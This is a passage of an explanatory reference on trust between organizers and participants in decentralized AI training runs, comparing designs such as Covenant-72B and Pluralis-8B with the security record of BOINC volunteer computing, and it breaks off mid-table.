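# Trust in the organizers and client software of decentralized AI training

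## How a training run spread over the internet works and who controls it

Decentralized training is a way of training one AI model on computers that have many different owners and no connection to each other except the ordinary internet. Companies normally train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in datacenters, where thousands of identical processors sit on very fast links and a single firm controls all of them. A decentralized run makes do with whatever its members bring, which may be a rack of rented accelerators or one gaming card at home. A handful of start-ups have trained models with billions of parameters this way. (Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns during training.)

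The organizer is the company, foundation or group that starts a run, writes its software and publishes the model. Participants contribute computing power but do not organize the run. A participant installs the organizer's client software on a machine, which then becomes a host. Software called the coordinator tracks the state of the run, assigns work and starts each round. It can operate on an ordinary server or on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, for example, describes the company's Psyche network as coordinated on the Solana blockchain.

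Slow connections explain most of the unusual design of these systems. In a datacenter, processors exchange corrections to the model after every small batch of text. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that doing the same over typical household upload speeds would stretch the training of a model with 671 billion parameters to about 5,000 years. The usual remedy is to let each participant train alone for a while and exchange only the accumulated result. DiLoCo, the best-known method of this kind, allowed up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance.

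### One round

The start-up Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or word fragments. The paper *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training procedure in enough detail to follow a single round.

A new host first needs the client software and the current weights, which it gets as a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in training. Covenant AI converted the training text into tokens beforehand and put it in online storage, and each participant downloaded its assigned portions. The host then trained on its own for 30 steps of 192 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long, for a total of nearly 12 million tokens before it had to send anything.

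Next the host subtracted its new weights from the weights it had started with. The difference is called a pseudo-gradient, and it is one kind of update, the general term for what participants send back. Sending the whole update would have taken far too long, so the client kept only the 64 largest values in every block of 4,096 and stored each in two bits. That made the update more than 146 times smaller. The client saved what it had left out and added most of it back before compressing the next update, so that small but persistent corrections were eventually sent.

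The participant uploaded the compressed update to its own storage space. A validator, a node that scores updates, chose which ones to use. All the hosts downloaded the chosen updates, averaged them and applied the average to their copy of the model. This merging step is aggregation. If θ stands for the shared weights, R for the number of chosen updates and Δ for each update, the calculation is

θ(new) = θ(old) − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) / R

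where α sets how far to move. For most of the run α was 1, and in that case (ignoring compression) the new model is simply the average of the models that the chosen participants trained. Every host ends the round with the same weights and starts the next. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by the company Prime Intellect, Epoch AI puts one cycle at about 38 minutes of separate training and 7 minutes of synchronizing.

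Even the initial download requires some trust. CrowdGPT, a small community project, makes this download unusually easy to check. *Crowd-v1*, which describes the project's starting model, gives checksums (digital fingerprints) for the weight files, so a client can detect a corrupted or altered download. The checksums are in the same repository as the weights, so anyone who could replace one could presumably replace the other. But the starting weights are random numbers generated from a published recipe with a fixed seed, so a suspicious participant could regenerate them to check the download, although no check this simple works once training has begun.

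### Whole copies and slices

Covenant-72B used data parallelism, in which every participant holds the whole model and trains it on different text. The smallest machine allowed to join therefore limits the size of the model. Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators, which Cruz prices at roughly $50 an hour in *Orion-100B*. Cruz works on a competing system and has a reason to stress the cost, but even so, probably few households could have joined.

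Pipeline parallelism divides the model into consecutive groups of layers, called stages, and gives each participating host one stage. A host receives intermediate results from the previous stage, runs them through its own layers and passes the output on. Corrections later travel back along the same route. Hosts can be much smaller than if each had to hold the whole model, but they must exchange data constantly because none can finish a calculation alone.

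Pluralis-8B, a run by the company Pluralis Research, worked this way, with seven stages. *AGORA* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that a host could take part using a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, but also needed 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a fast connection. Several hosts held copies of the same stage. Each host corrected its own copy, and every 20 steps the hosts averaged a rotating 5% of their weights to keep the copies from drifting apart.

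No participant in Pluralis-8B ever had the full weights, but Pluralis itself probably did. It ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines, kept four machines in each of the five stages between, and saved regular checkpoints to cloud storage. Avraham and colleagues nevertheless say that their design prevents any single party from ever having the full weights. They also acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", and they aim to remove that dependence later.

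Participants can also help later in a model's development, when developers improve the model by scoring its attempts at problems. In INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI calls the largest decentralized run of this type, more than 800 nodes helped generate the attempts. Most of this reference concerns runs that train a model from scratch.

### Four decisions

In any design, somebody has to decide who joins, what code runs, which updates count and which weights to publish. The two 2026 reports describe the mechanics, which are often less decentralized than the terminology suggests.

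Admission is the most visible of these decisions. A permissioned run admits only approved participants, while a permissionless run admits anyone who meets published conditions. Pluralis calls Pluralis-8B permissionless, but every node had to pass through one service, the Authorizer, and Pluralis could change the entry requirements during the run.

Organizers can keep control of the code after they release the first client. The Authorizer could turn away any host whose client differed from the official build. That protects the model from tampering, but a participant who distrusts part of the program can't remove it and stay in the run. Organizers can also change the training recipe midway. When Covenant-72B attracted fewer participants than its schedule assumed, the team held the learning rate (the size of each correction) flat for 13,500 steps. Later, when progress stalled, they cut α to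 0.65. Both changes look like sensible engineering, but with them the team altered what every participant's machine was contributing to.

In Covenant-72B, the validator chose which updates to use, under scoring rules described in a later section. Updates did not compete in this way in Pluralis-8B, but only Pluralis's own machines did the averaging. Avraham and colleagues give a practical reason: if a home computer disappeared halfway through, its share of the weights would go unaveraged for everyone. This is a good reason, but it still meant that participants' work reached the shared model through the organizer's computers.

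The weights that the public downloads need not be the ones that come out of the last shared round of training. Covenant AI trained its model offline on a further 14.8 billion tokens to make it usable as a chat assistant. It released checkpoints from before and after this phase, so others can compare them. Teutonic-I, a 2026 run on the Bittensor blockchain, merged no updates. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the model's public description, competitors downloaded the current best checkpoint, trained it however they liked and submitted the result, which replaced it if it predicted text better by a set margin. There were 203 successful challenges, but someone still had to judge which checkpoint was best, and the description lists the 191st winner. The mix of test data changed during the competition, which might explain why a later winner was not the better model.

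### Trust in both directions

When an organizer accepts strangers, a participant may send garbage, copy another's work to collect a reward, or try to damage the model. Cruz recounts that when his team opened its training system to everyone in June 2025, it collapsed almost immediately from overload and deliberate attacks. Much of the engineering in this field guards against such participants. In Pluralis-8B, the defences included the check on the client's code and signed credentials that let hosts recognize each other. The Authorizer's signature was the root of trust for the whole network.

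Participants and later users also have to trust the organizer, and the rest of this reference is about that trust. Participants run somebody else's program on their own machines, often for weeks. Avraham and colleagues note that Pluralis had no privileged channel into participants' computers once they had joined. That is somewhat reassuring, but harmful code in the client itself could do damage without such a channel. How much a participant stands to lose also depends on whose computer it is, since a rented machine holds far less of its user's personal data than a home computer does. Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* describes an early Prime Intellect run, apparently INTELLECT-1, that people could join only by renting processors the company had selected, through the company's own platform.

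People who download the finished model usually took no part in the run, so they depend on the organizer's account of the data, code and updates behind the weights, which can be incomplete. The description of Teutonic-I, for example, does not identify the 12 datasets in its global data configuration. Loading the model also requires custom code from the same repository, and users are advised to review that code first.

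### The runs so far

The table below gives the main runs. A dash means that the source named in the last column has no figure.

| Run | Date | Size | Participants | Who could join | Organizer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10B parameters, 1T tokens | Up to 14 nodes (112 H100 processors) | Approved participants | Prime Intellect | Lidin and colleagues |
| Psyche Consilience | 2025 | 40B, 1.2T tokens | – | Approved participants | Nous Research | Lidin and colleagues |
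| Covenant-72B | Reported March 2026 | 72B, about 1.1T tokens | About 20, or more than 70 (see below) | Anyone with the hardware | Covenant AI | Lidin and colleagues |
| Pluralis-8B | May 14 to June 23, 2026 | 8.6B, 500B tokens | 330 nodes, about 60 at a time | Anyone meeting the requirements, up to a cap | Pluralis Research | Avraham and colleagues |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100B, 1.1B tokens | 48 single processors | Closed test on rented hardware | Macrocosmos | Cruz |
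| Teutonic-I | June 2 to August 10, 2026 | 8.6B (marketed as 10B) | – | Open competition | Teutonic, on Bittensor | dendriteholdings |

Published participant counts for Covenant-72B differ. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter on AI research, reports about 20 distinct peers with eight B200s each. TAO Daily, a cryptocurrency trade site, reports "70+ independent peers" in *Templar’s Covenant-72B Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed*. Both could be right if about 20 peers took part at any one time and the membership changed during the run, though neither Clark nor TAO Daily states this explicitly. The 330 nodes of Pluralis-8B are machines, not people, and successful requests to join came from 208 internet addresses. An earlier open run by Pluralis, for a 7.5-billion-parameter model, drew more than 1,700 consumer-grade processors.

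Orion-100B has the most parameters of any model in the table and is the least finished. Macrocosmos ran it for about two days to test whether the system worked, then stopped it to save money. The company still planned to add participation by untrusted outsiders but had not yet done so.

None of these models is close to the state of the art. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Teutonic-I reportedly scored 75.3%, but nobody had independently reproduced that result when the model's description appeared. There is also no record of anyone checking whether the training data contained test questions.

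In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest training runs. The gap was narrowing, because decentralized runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, while frontier training was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends held, decentralized training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI does not expect that to happen this decade, mainly because it doubts that small organizers can gather enough hardware. Its comparisons with the largest volunteer computing project and with the Bitcoin network suggest that today's training networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold.

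The 2026 runs do not yet show another twentyfold jump. Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs at the time of its analysis used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Pluralis-8B used 3.08 × 10²², which is below that range, and a standard rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token) puts Covenant-72B within it, at about 5 × 10²³. Teutonic-I could be an exception, since its competitors trained separately and nobody seems to have totaled the operations they used.

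## What the record of volunteer computing shows

Volunteer computing, in which people let strangers' programs run on their home computers, began long before anyone trained AI models this way. SETI@home, which searched radio telescope data for signs of technology beyond Earth, opened to the public in May 1999 and soon had more than a million volunteers. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins fold, started at Stanford University around the same time. Most volunteer computing projects run on BOINC, a shared platform from the University of California, Berkeley.

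### How strangers came to run an organizer's programs

SETI@home began as a single program. David Anderson, one of its founders and the main author of BOINC, recalls in *A brief history of BOINC* (2022) that every change to the scientific analysis required all the volunteers to download and install a new version. The team wanted to change the analysis often without involving them, so he separated the part that fetches and runs work from the part that does the science. This separation also creates the trust problem, because a volunteer agrees once and the organizer can go on sending new programs for years.

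A BOINC volunteer installs the client, picks one or more projects and creates an account with each. The client periodically requests work from each project's server, downloads a program and its data, runs the program and uploads the output. New jobs normally use the project's latest version of the program.

A volunteer therefore depends on two organizers, the Berkeley team that writes the client and the project that writes the programs the client runs. The client is open source, but the projects' programs don't have to be. Authority over the client was also quite concentrated. Anderson set up a committee in 2016 to make BOINC independent of himself and Berkeley, but effectively disbanded it in 2021. He had concluded that authority still lay with the copyright owner, the university, "in other words me". In a run like Pluralis-8B, one company both writes the client and decides what it computes.

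In *BOINC*, a technical description of the platform, Anderson (2019) counts about 30 projects and 700,000 active devices. His history, which he updated in April 2026, puts the number of computers at 60,000 and falling. He lists heat, electricity bills and "at least the perception of a security risk" among the things that put people off.

Folding@home kept its own software. According to Anderson, its engineers thought BOINC was far too complicated. There is much less evidence about Folding@home's security than about BOINC's, so most of what follows is about BOINC. In the forum thread *Folding@Home security practices*, a prospective volunteer repeats the project's claim that 2,048-bit digital signatures protect incoming data and outgoing results, then asks what would stop malware from running inside a job.

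### Signed programs and offline keys

If a hacker broke into a project's server and replaced the scientific program with malware, thousands of clients would download it automatically. BOINC defends against this with code signing. The project uses a private key to sign a digital fingerprint of every program file. The client receives the matching public key when the volunteer joins the project, and uses it to check that each file it downloads matches its signature. Anyone with the public key can check signatures but can't use it to make new ones.

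Code signing works only if a hacker can't get the private key. Anderson recommends keeping it on a physically secure computer that never connects to any network. Somebody carries each new program to that machine on a USB drive, signs it there and carries the signature back. A hacker who controlled the whole server still couldn't make volunteers' clients accept new code.

A new project starts with a weaker arrangement. According to BOINC's *Code signing*, a page of the platform's documentation from March 2026, setting up a project creates both keys on the server. The page advises encrypting the private key there and decrypting it only to release a program. It also acknowledges that a program recording keystrokes could defeat this, and suggests the offline machine for anyone who wants to be "extremely secure". It is unclear how many projects use one.

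SZTAKI, a research institute in Budapest, wanted to move programs between projects. Under the ordinary scheme, the receiving server would have needed to keep its private key on hand to sign each program that arrived. BOINC's documentation describes storing the key on the server as "a great security risk". SZTAKI instead built a method based on certificates, which identify whoever is responsible for a program.

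The signature check can also fail. INCIBE's *CVE-2009-0126* (2009), an entry in a Spanish catalogue of software flaws, describes a bug in two versions of the BOINC client. The client used a standard function to check signatures but ignored its return value, so a malformed signature could pass. INCIBE rates the flaw as medium severity.

Signing by hand is slow, and BOINC's developers have found ways to do less of it. They never required signatures on a job's input files. Anderson noted that a project could therefore sign one general program and send everything else as input, including a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). A hacker on the server could then substitute a different virtual machine. Anderson considered the danger small because the virtual machine could reach only its own input and output files.

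In 2025 Anderson's team deployed a similar system for containers, which are lighter packages holding a program and everything it needs. Anderson explains that the scientist's program now travels with the job, and the application contains only a wrapper that starts the container. If job files are still unsigned, the offline key protects only the wrapper. Safety would then depend on how well the container isolates the scientist's program from the volunteer's computer. The change makes BOINC much easier for scientists to use, but it weakens what was probably the platform's best protection against a hacked server.

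### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file, not that the file is harmless. A dishonest project can sign its own malware, and every client attached to that project will accept it.

A careless project can do the same by accident. BOINC's *Server security* (2026) warns project staff that misusing the protections could, in the worst case, turn a project into a distributor of malicious software to many computers. It tells them to examine every change to their source code and to make sure that third-party libraries are safe. If an attacker inserts malicious code into one of those libraries, the staff may unknowingly sign it, even on a secure offline machine.

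Some projects may not have managed this well. Anderson writes that most projects modified the server software against his repeated advice, which made it hard for them to install later versions. He also complains that BOINC's volunteer developers wouldn't spend a few hours a week on dull jobs such as renewing a code-signing certificate. These are one man's recollections, and he had fallen out with some of the people involved, but he knew the projects well.

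Finally, someone can steal or leak the key. An undated post by IBM gives two examples from outside volunteer computing: attackers targeted Adobe's code-signing system to sign malware, and the hardware maker D-Link accidentally published its own signing keys. A BOINC project might find it hard to recover from a stolen key. When a project changes keys, it signs the new one with the old one so that volunteers notice nothing. A thief with the old key and control of the server could presumably introduce their own key the same way.

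### Restricted accounts and the choice of project

Volunteers can protect themselves from a dishonest or careless project only by limiting what the program can do or by not running it.

BOINC can run projects' programs under a separate user account with few privileges, so that they can't read or change the volunteer's own files. Sources disagree about whether this happens by default on Windows. Anderson writes that the Windows and Mac installers create such an account. A 2023 BOINC page for volunteers lists only Mac OS X and some versions of Linux as having the protection by default, and IBM says Windows users have to turn it on. Windows accounted for 85% of the desktops and laptops, so if IBM is right, most volunteers probably ran projects' programs without this protection.

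The client also stops jobs that use too much memory, disk space or computation, as Anderson, Christensen and Allen describe in *Designing a Runtime System for Volunteer Computing*. But the project sets those limits, so they are more useful for catching bugs than for stopping a malicious project. Virtual machines gave much stronger isolation, but they didn't work with programs that use graphics processors (GPUs), which are the ones that matter for AI training. Containers, which are newer, do support GPUs.

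Volunteers also choose which projects to join. BOINC's developers vet projects and distribute a list, which the client shows as a menu. If a project publishes its source code, volunteers can compile the program themselves and have the client run their version. Anderson reports that SETI@home volunteers used this option to write faster versions, many of which the project later adopted. It also lets volunteers run only code they have read, though reading a large scientific program takes far more time than most people would spend.

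Many volunteers would rather not choose individual projects, so BOINC supports account managers, which are websites that tell the client which projects to join and leave. On one of these, Science United, volunteers select only the areas of science they like, and the site assigns the projects. This is easier, but it adds another organization for the volunteer to trust.

### Repeating the work to catch false results

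Projects also have to protect themselves from volunteers. A volunteer's computer may return a wrong answer because its hardware is faulty or because its owner wants to earn credit (the points BOINC awards for work) without doing the work. The standard remedy is replication, in which the server gives the same job to unrelated computers and compares their answers. The quorum is the number of completed answers the server needs before it can decide whether to accept one.

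Suppose a job's answer is one number, the quorum is two, and the project treats answers as equal if they differ by less than 0.001. If host A returns 4.1302 and host B returns 4.1305, the answers agree, so the server accepts one of them and credits both volunteers. If B instead returns 7.9000, there is no majority, and the server sends a third copy of the job to host C. If C then returns 4.1303, A and C form a majority, and B gets no credit. If all three disagree, the server keeps sending copies until a majority appears or it reaches a preset limit.

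A simple calculation shows how much protection this gives. Let an attacker control a fraction f of all hosts, make them all return the same false answer, and assume that the server hands out jobs at random. The attacker wins if the first two copies both reach their machines, or if one of the two does and the third copy does as well:

P = f² + 2f²(1 − f) = 3f² − 2f³

An attacker with 1% of the hosts corrupts about 3 jobs in 10,000, and one with 10% corrupts 280. Replication therefore works very well against scattered cheats but much less well against one person with many machines.

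Repeating every job on another host also at least halves the useful computing power. To repeat fewer jobs, BOINC counts how many correct results in a row each host has returned with each version of a program. Once the count passes a threshold, the server repeats that host's jobs only occasionally, and less often as the count rises. Anderson maintains that the error rate stays low even with malicious volunteers. A patient attacker could still build up a good record before starting to cheat, although the occasional repeats would catch some of the cheating.

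Deciding whether two answers agree can be difficult, because processors and mathematical libraries differ in how they round numbers. A small tolerance is enough for stable calculations, but in many physical simulations tiny differences grow until two correct answers no longer resemble each other. For these simulations, BOINC sends all copies of a job to computers similar enough to produce identical results. It can also require every copy to use the same version of the program, since a CPU version and a GPU version may both give correct answers that can't be compared.

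### The claim of a clean record

According to IBM's post, BOINC's website claims that nobody has attributed a security incident to BOINC. IBM was not neutral, because it ran its own project, World Community Grid, on the platform, but it had examined the software more closely than most. Before IBM moved the project to BOINC, its security experts reviewed the code and found vulnerabilities, which Anderson says he fixed. Anderson is a little more cautious than the website, writing that flaws turned up in BOINC's web code a few times but "none was exploited as far as I know".

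Outsiders can do little to check for break-ins, because each project runs its own server and a break-in would become known only if that project noticed it and told someone. Anderson makes a similar point about software testing: "Absence of bug reports doesn't mean absence of bugs."

BOINC has run on millions of computers since 2004, for about 50 projects. Malware sent to all of a large project's volunteers would probably have set off antivirus programs and drawn angry forum posts, so the claim that no such attack has happened is fairly believable. A quiet attack on a few selected hosts could easily have gone unnoticed, which makes it almost impossible to check whether one has occurred.

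### The look-alike servers of 2024

The best-documented misuse of BOINC affected people who had never volunteered. The security company Huntress began seeing the attacks on July 4, 2024, and described them in *Fake Browser Updates Lead to BOINC Volunteer Computing Software* (2024). A victim visited a hacked website, saw a fake prompt to update the browser and ran the download. One branch of the attack installed AsyncRAT, a known remote-control program, and another installed the genuine BOINC client.

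The attackers used a script to put the BOINC client in a folder with a random name, rename it to resemble a system program and create a scheduled task to run it. They had configured the client to contact servers whose names imitated Rosetta@home, a real BOINC project. Through these servers, they could collect information about the computer, transfer files and send programs for it to run. They did not need to break BOINC's code signing, because a client gets a project's public key from the project it joins. These clients would presumably have accepted anything the attackers signed.

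The genuine client may also have looked less suspicious than ordinary malware because, as Huntress notes, it carried a valid signature.

On July 15, one server listed 8,453 connected clients and the other 1,579, a little over 10,000 in total if no machine was on both lists. Neither had sent out any tasks. Huntress suggests that the attackers might have planned to sell access to the computers, perhaps to ransomware groups, but it had no evidence of their purpose. Arctic Wolf, another security company, did not learn the purpose either, because its staff contained the intrusions they handled before the attackers got far enough to reveal it (*Abusing BOINC*, 2024).

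BOINC's community noticed the misuse first. Forum posts about it go back to June 26, and a project administrator also posted there. When Huntress contacted the project, its administrators already knew. Their only known response was to discuss the misuse publicly. They could perhaps have done little else quickly, since anyone can download open-source software and set up a server for it.

The case is consistent with BOINC's claim about its record, at least on a narrow reading, because no real project attacked its volunteers and nobody exploited a flaw in the client. But it shows how much power the client gives to whoever runs the server.

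### What carries over to AI training

BOINC's protections for hosts carry over best to decentralized AI training. An offline signing key and a restricted account work the same way, and have the same gaps, whether the program folds proteins or trains a language model. Newer signing and sandboxing tools, which a later section covers, improve on BOINC's versions but do not solve the basic problem of a dishonest organizer.

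BOINC's practice of letting volunteers run their own builds is harder to copy. BOINC can allow this because it compares results, and if they match, it hardly matters who compiled the program. Pluralis, by contrast, turned away any host whose client differed from the official one.

Comparing results works much less well for training, mainly because the steps depend on one another. BOINC's jobs are separate, so a false answer that gets through spoils only one job, which the project can run again. In training, every round starts from the previous round's weights, so a bad update affects everything after it. Removing it means going back to an earlier checkpoint and discarding the work done since. Delays are also a bigger problem. Anderson suggests deadlines of a few weeks for BOINC jobs that aren't urgent, but in training, waiting for a third host to settle a disagreement would hold up everyone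 else.

Rounding also makes it harder to compare copies of the same work, because small differences between GPUs can grow over many steps of separate training. Compression like Covenant-72B's, which keeps only the largest values, can make this worse, since a tiny difference near the cut-off could change which values the client sends. An organizer could allow some tolerance, but an attacker might be able to hide a small, consistent bias within it. Sending copies only to identical hardware, as BOINC does for unstable simulations, would avoid some of these differences but leave fewer participants able to check each other. A later section describes methods for recomputing training steps despite these differences.

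Projects can also check some scientific results against a known rule, such as that total energy stays constant in a physical simulation. There is no comparable rule for updates to a language model. An update is a long list of small numbers, and neither a volunteer nor an expert could tell by looking at it whether it makes the model better at arithmetic or teaches it something harmful. Participants also can't inspect an update to find out what the organizer is really training.

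BOINC's apparently clean record is weaker evidence for networks whose hosts hold money. BOINC's credit is only points, but the platform still needed defences against people who faked results to get it. (Others later created a cryptocurrency, Gridcoin, that rewards BOINC credit.) Some AI training networks pay participants in cryptocurrency, which gives cheats a stronger reason to try. Participants may also keep the keys to a digital wallet on the host, where a malicious client could find them. The attackers of 2024 controlled thousands of computers and, as far as anyone knows, had not yet used them. They might have acted sooner if those computers had held wallets.

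## Who is allowed to join a run

A BOINC project can accept almost anyone, because it can repeat a stranger's work and discard a false answer. Training runs can't do that nearly as easily, so their organizers are more careful about who joins. Some approve each participant themselves, Pluralis built a program to check applicants, and Covenant AI let people register on a blockchain.

### Approval by the organizer

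The simplest rule is a whitelist, a list of participants the organizer has approved in advance. Lidin and colleagues describe both INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience as whitelisted. They had a reason to stress this, since open participation was a main selling point of their own run. But their description fits Tom's Guide's account of an early Prime Intellect run, which people could join only by renting processors the company had selected.

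Psyche is a useful case because it combined a whitelist with a blockchain. Nous Research says that coordination on Solana gives it a "censorship-resistant network". Outsiders may well find such a network hard to block, but an organizer with a whitelist can still leave out anyone it likes. (A later section looks at the admission keys in Psyche's contracts.)

A whitelist is simple to implement, and the organizer knows whom to contact when something breaks. The organizer doesn't have to publish the criteria for joining, so people who are left out may never learn how they could have qualified.

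### The automatic gate in Pluralis-8B

Pluralis wanted hosts to train together without a leader, but Avraham and colleagues concede that "participation cannot be unconditional", because an unknown machine may be too slow, unreliable or hostile. Every node in Pluralis-8B therefore had to pass through a single service, the Authorizer.

An applicant starts the client and enters an access token from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. According to Pluralis' *Running Agora*, the client then tests the internet connection, downloads the weights it will need and waits for authorization.

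The Authorizer can make four kinds of check, and Pluralis can switch each one on or off:

- **Capability:** whether the machine has enough memory and a fast enough connection, and whether its graphics card is on the list of accepted models.
- **Integrity:** whether the client is an official, unmodified build.
- **Reachability:** whether other hosts can connect to the machine.
- **Accountability:** whether the applicant has logged in to an account, so that Pluralis can later bar a single machine or everything under that account.

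Applicants who pass may still have to queue. The hosts find each other through a shared directory spread across their own machines, and this directory reorganizes itself whenever somebody joins. Many newcomers joining at once could destabilize the run, so the Authorizer lets them in gradually. It also assigns each newcomer to a stage of the model that is short of machines.

When the Authorizer admits a host, it issues a signed credential that contains the host's identity, its public key and an expiry time. When two hosts connect, each checks the Authorizer's signature on the other's credential, then checks that the other holds the matching private key. They can do this without contacting the Authorizer, and a stolen credential is useless without the private key.

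The new host still can't influence the model, because its downloaded weights are usually out of date. In Pluralis-8B, a new host spent 400 steps absorbing the other hosts' averaged weights, then 100 steps doing real work whose results didn't yet count towards the average. At about 50 seconds per step, this took roughly seven hours.

Pluralis had good engineering reasons for some of its entry requirements. It asked for a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second after estimating that a host might need between 113 and 186. In its test of a simplified system with 16 simulated contributors, fewer than 15% of averaging rounds were incomplete at 200 megabits per second, and the failure rate was higher at 50 and 100.

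A technically sensible requirement can still exclude most of the world. Pluralis rejected connections with a round-trip delay of more than 80 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so even a perfectly straight cable could not be longer than 8,000 kilometres. The other hosts were in North America, and Pluralis warns in its *quick start* that machines elsewhere "are routinely rejected". A volunteer in India could not have met the limit over fibre, however good their equipment.

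Other restrictions were a matter of choice. Pluralis accepted only consumer graphics cards and one datacenter model, the L40S. Avraham and colleagues say more powerful datacenter cards would have worked, but they wanted to test the system under difficult conditions and show that it didn't depend on those cards.

The biggest obstacle was the limited number of places. Pluralis allowed at most 60 outside machines at a time, and those places filled within two days. Over the whole run, 612 internet addresses sent more than 3.3 million requests to join, and the Authorizer refused 99.98% of them. That rate exaggerates how hard it was to join, because a single client often sent thousands of requests before it got in. About a third of the addresses succeeded at least once, after a median wait of 5.8 hours, and the slowest tenth of those waited two days or more.

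The run was full in 89% of the refusals. Most of the others were for malformed requests. Pluralis limited the number of participants because too many copies of the same stage can drift apart and slow the training. Applicants refused because of this limit could only wait for a place to open.

### Registration on Bittensor

Covenant-72B ran on Subnet 3 of Bittensor, a blockchain divided into subnets that each pay participants for a particular kind of work. Participants didn't need Covenant AI's approval to join. Under Bittensor's general rules, a participant registers a key on the blockchain and receives one of a limited number of places in the subnet. Registration normally requires a fee in TAO, the network's currency, and the fee varies with demand. When all the places are taken, a newcomer can displace a participant with a low score.

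For most people, the fee was probably a smaller obstacle than the minimum of eight B200 accelerators, which would cost around $36,000 a month at Cruz's price of roughly $50 an hour. Pluralis-8B needed a single consumer card.

Participants also had to store their updates with the company Cloudflare. If Cloudflare closed someone's account, that person presumably could no longer contribute, even with a valid blockchain registration.

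Registered participants had no guarantee that the run would use their work. The system was set up to have slightly more active participants than each round needed, so that others could quickly replace anyone who dropped out. Somebody was therefore left out of every round, and the next section explains how the validator decided who.

### Why checking the client proves so little

In describing its earlier open run, Pluralis calls the kind of integrity check it uses "a weak form of verification" and says that it should eventually add checks on the work done in each stage and training methods that tolerate malicious participants. Its documentation for Agora, the system behind Pluralis-8B, still lists defences against hostile participants as "not yet implemented".

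A simple example shows the problem. Suppose the Authorizer sends a random number n and asks the host to return

r = H(n, C)

where C is the client's code and H is a function that turns its input into a short digital fingerprint. The random number stops the host from reusing an old answer. But anyone can download the official client, so a cheat can keep a clean copy, calculate r from it and run a different program for the training. The Authorizer receives exactly the answer an honest host would have sent.

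Neither hiding a secret key inside the client nor repeating the check solves this. The owner of the machine can search its files and memory for the key, and can answer every check from the clean copy. The owner could even leave the client untouched and alter a library or driver it depends on.

The Authorizer's only information about a host comes from messages the host sends, and the host's owner controls those messages. The signed credential shows only that somebody holds a particular private key, which is a file the owner can copy to another computer. Pluralis has no privileged channel into the machine, so it can't directly confirm that the machine is doing its assigned work.

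Speed tests are a little harder to fake because the owner of a slow machine can't just report a high speed, but the owner could still forward the test's questions to a faster machine. Stronger evidence about the software would require a secret that even the owner can't extract, and some processors have one built in for this purpose. A later section covers how well this technique, called hardware attestation, works.

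The integrity check still catches outdated clients and careless tampering. Refusals for these reasons, together with those for unreachable machines and invalid tokens, made up less than 0.5% of all refusals in Pluralis-8B. That figure counts only refusals, so it doesn't measure how many modified clients passed the check and joined the run.

### The arguments for approval

One reason to know who the participants are is to hold them accountable. Avraham and colleagues give this reason for their automatic gate, where each node logs in so that a participant who misbehaves "can be identified and barred". Barring works better against accounts than against people, because anyone can open a free Hugging Face account. A person Pluralis had barred could probably return under another name.

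Approval also makes it harder for one person to pose as many participants (a Sybil attack). Pluralis limits each account to two active machines, so an attacker would need 30 accounts and 60 suitable machines to fill all 60 outside places in a run like Pluralis-8B, and would have to wait for the machines to get through the queue. The attacker also couldn't choose to put them all on one stage, because the Authorizer assigns the stages.

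Bittensor instead charges a fee for each registration, which makes fake identities expensive without anyone having to know who the participants are. The fee deters hobbyists more than well-funded attackers, though, and an attacker may earn some of it back in rewards. An organizer that has met its participants is better protected against fake identities than either system, but it can accept only as many people as it has time to vet.

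Organizers may also have legal reasons to approve participants. For example, an organizer that pays participants might have to make sure none of them are under sanctions, which is hard if it knows them only by a key on a blockchain. Supporters of open runs could reply that an organizer can check identities against published rules without choosing participants at its discretion. That would meet the legal need, but participants would lose their anonymity.

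### The arguments for openness

Lidin and colleagues argue that earlier projects "fall short of fully democratizing participation because they rely on whitelisted contributors". Removing the whitelist takes away one person's power to turn people away, but a run that needs eight B200s per participant is still open mainly to companies and a few wealthy enthusiasts. Pluralis-8B had a gatekeeper, but many more people could probably have joined it.

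Another argument is that open networks are harder to shut down. In the Agora documentation, Pluralis imagines a government suddenly revoking cloud computing contracts, and says that training "should continue at reduced throughput rather than halt". Pluralis-8B could not have continued, because its first and last stages ran only on Pluralis's own cloud machines, and the model couldn't complete a training step without them. If the Authorizer had gone offline as well, nobody new could have joined, and existing hosts would presumably have dropped out as their credentials expired.

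Participants may want a run to be hard to stop, so that it survives a hostile government or a company that loses interest. But they would probably want somebody to be able to stop it quickly if the client turned out to contain malware or the model to be dangerous.

Openness should also attract more hardware. The documentation points out that contributing an idle gaming card costs its owner only electricity, and that many university departments have older machines to offer. It mentions the V100, an old datacenter card that Pluralis-8B's own rules excluded. The potential pool may be very large, but organizers have so far used only the part that suited each run.

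### How much trust a permissionless run still needs

Lidin and colleagues call their participants "trustless peers", and Avraham and colleagues write of "trustless participation". Both phrases mostly mean that the organizer can work with participants it doesn't trust, but participants may still have to trust the organizer.

The table compares who can act against a participant under each system. The entries for whitelisted runs describe whitelists in general, but individual organizers may have set further rules.

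| | Whitelist | Pluralis-8B | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse entry | The organizer | Pluralis, through the Authorizer's rules and the limit on places | Nobody has to approve applicants, but they need a place, the fee and the hardware |
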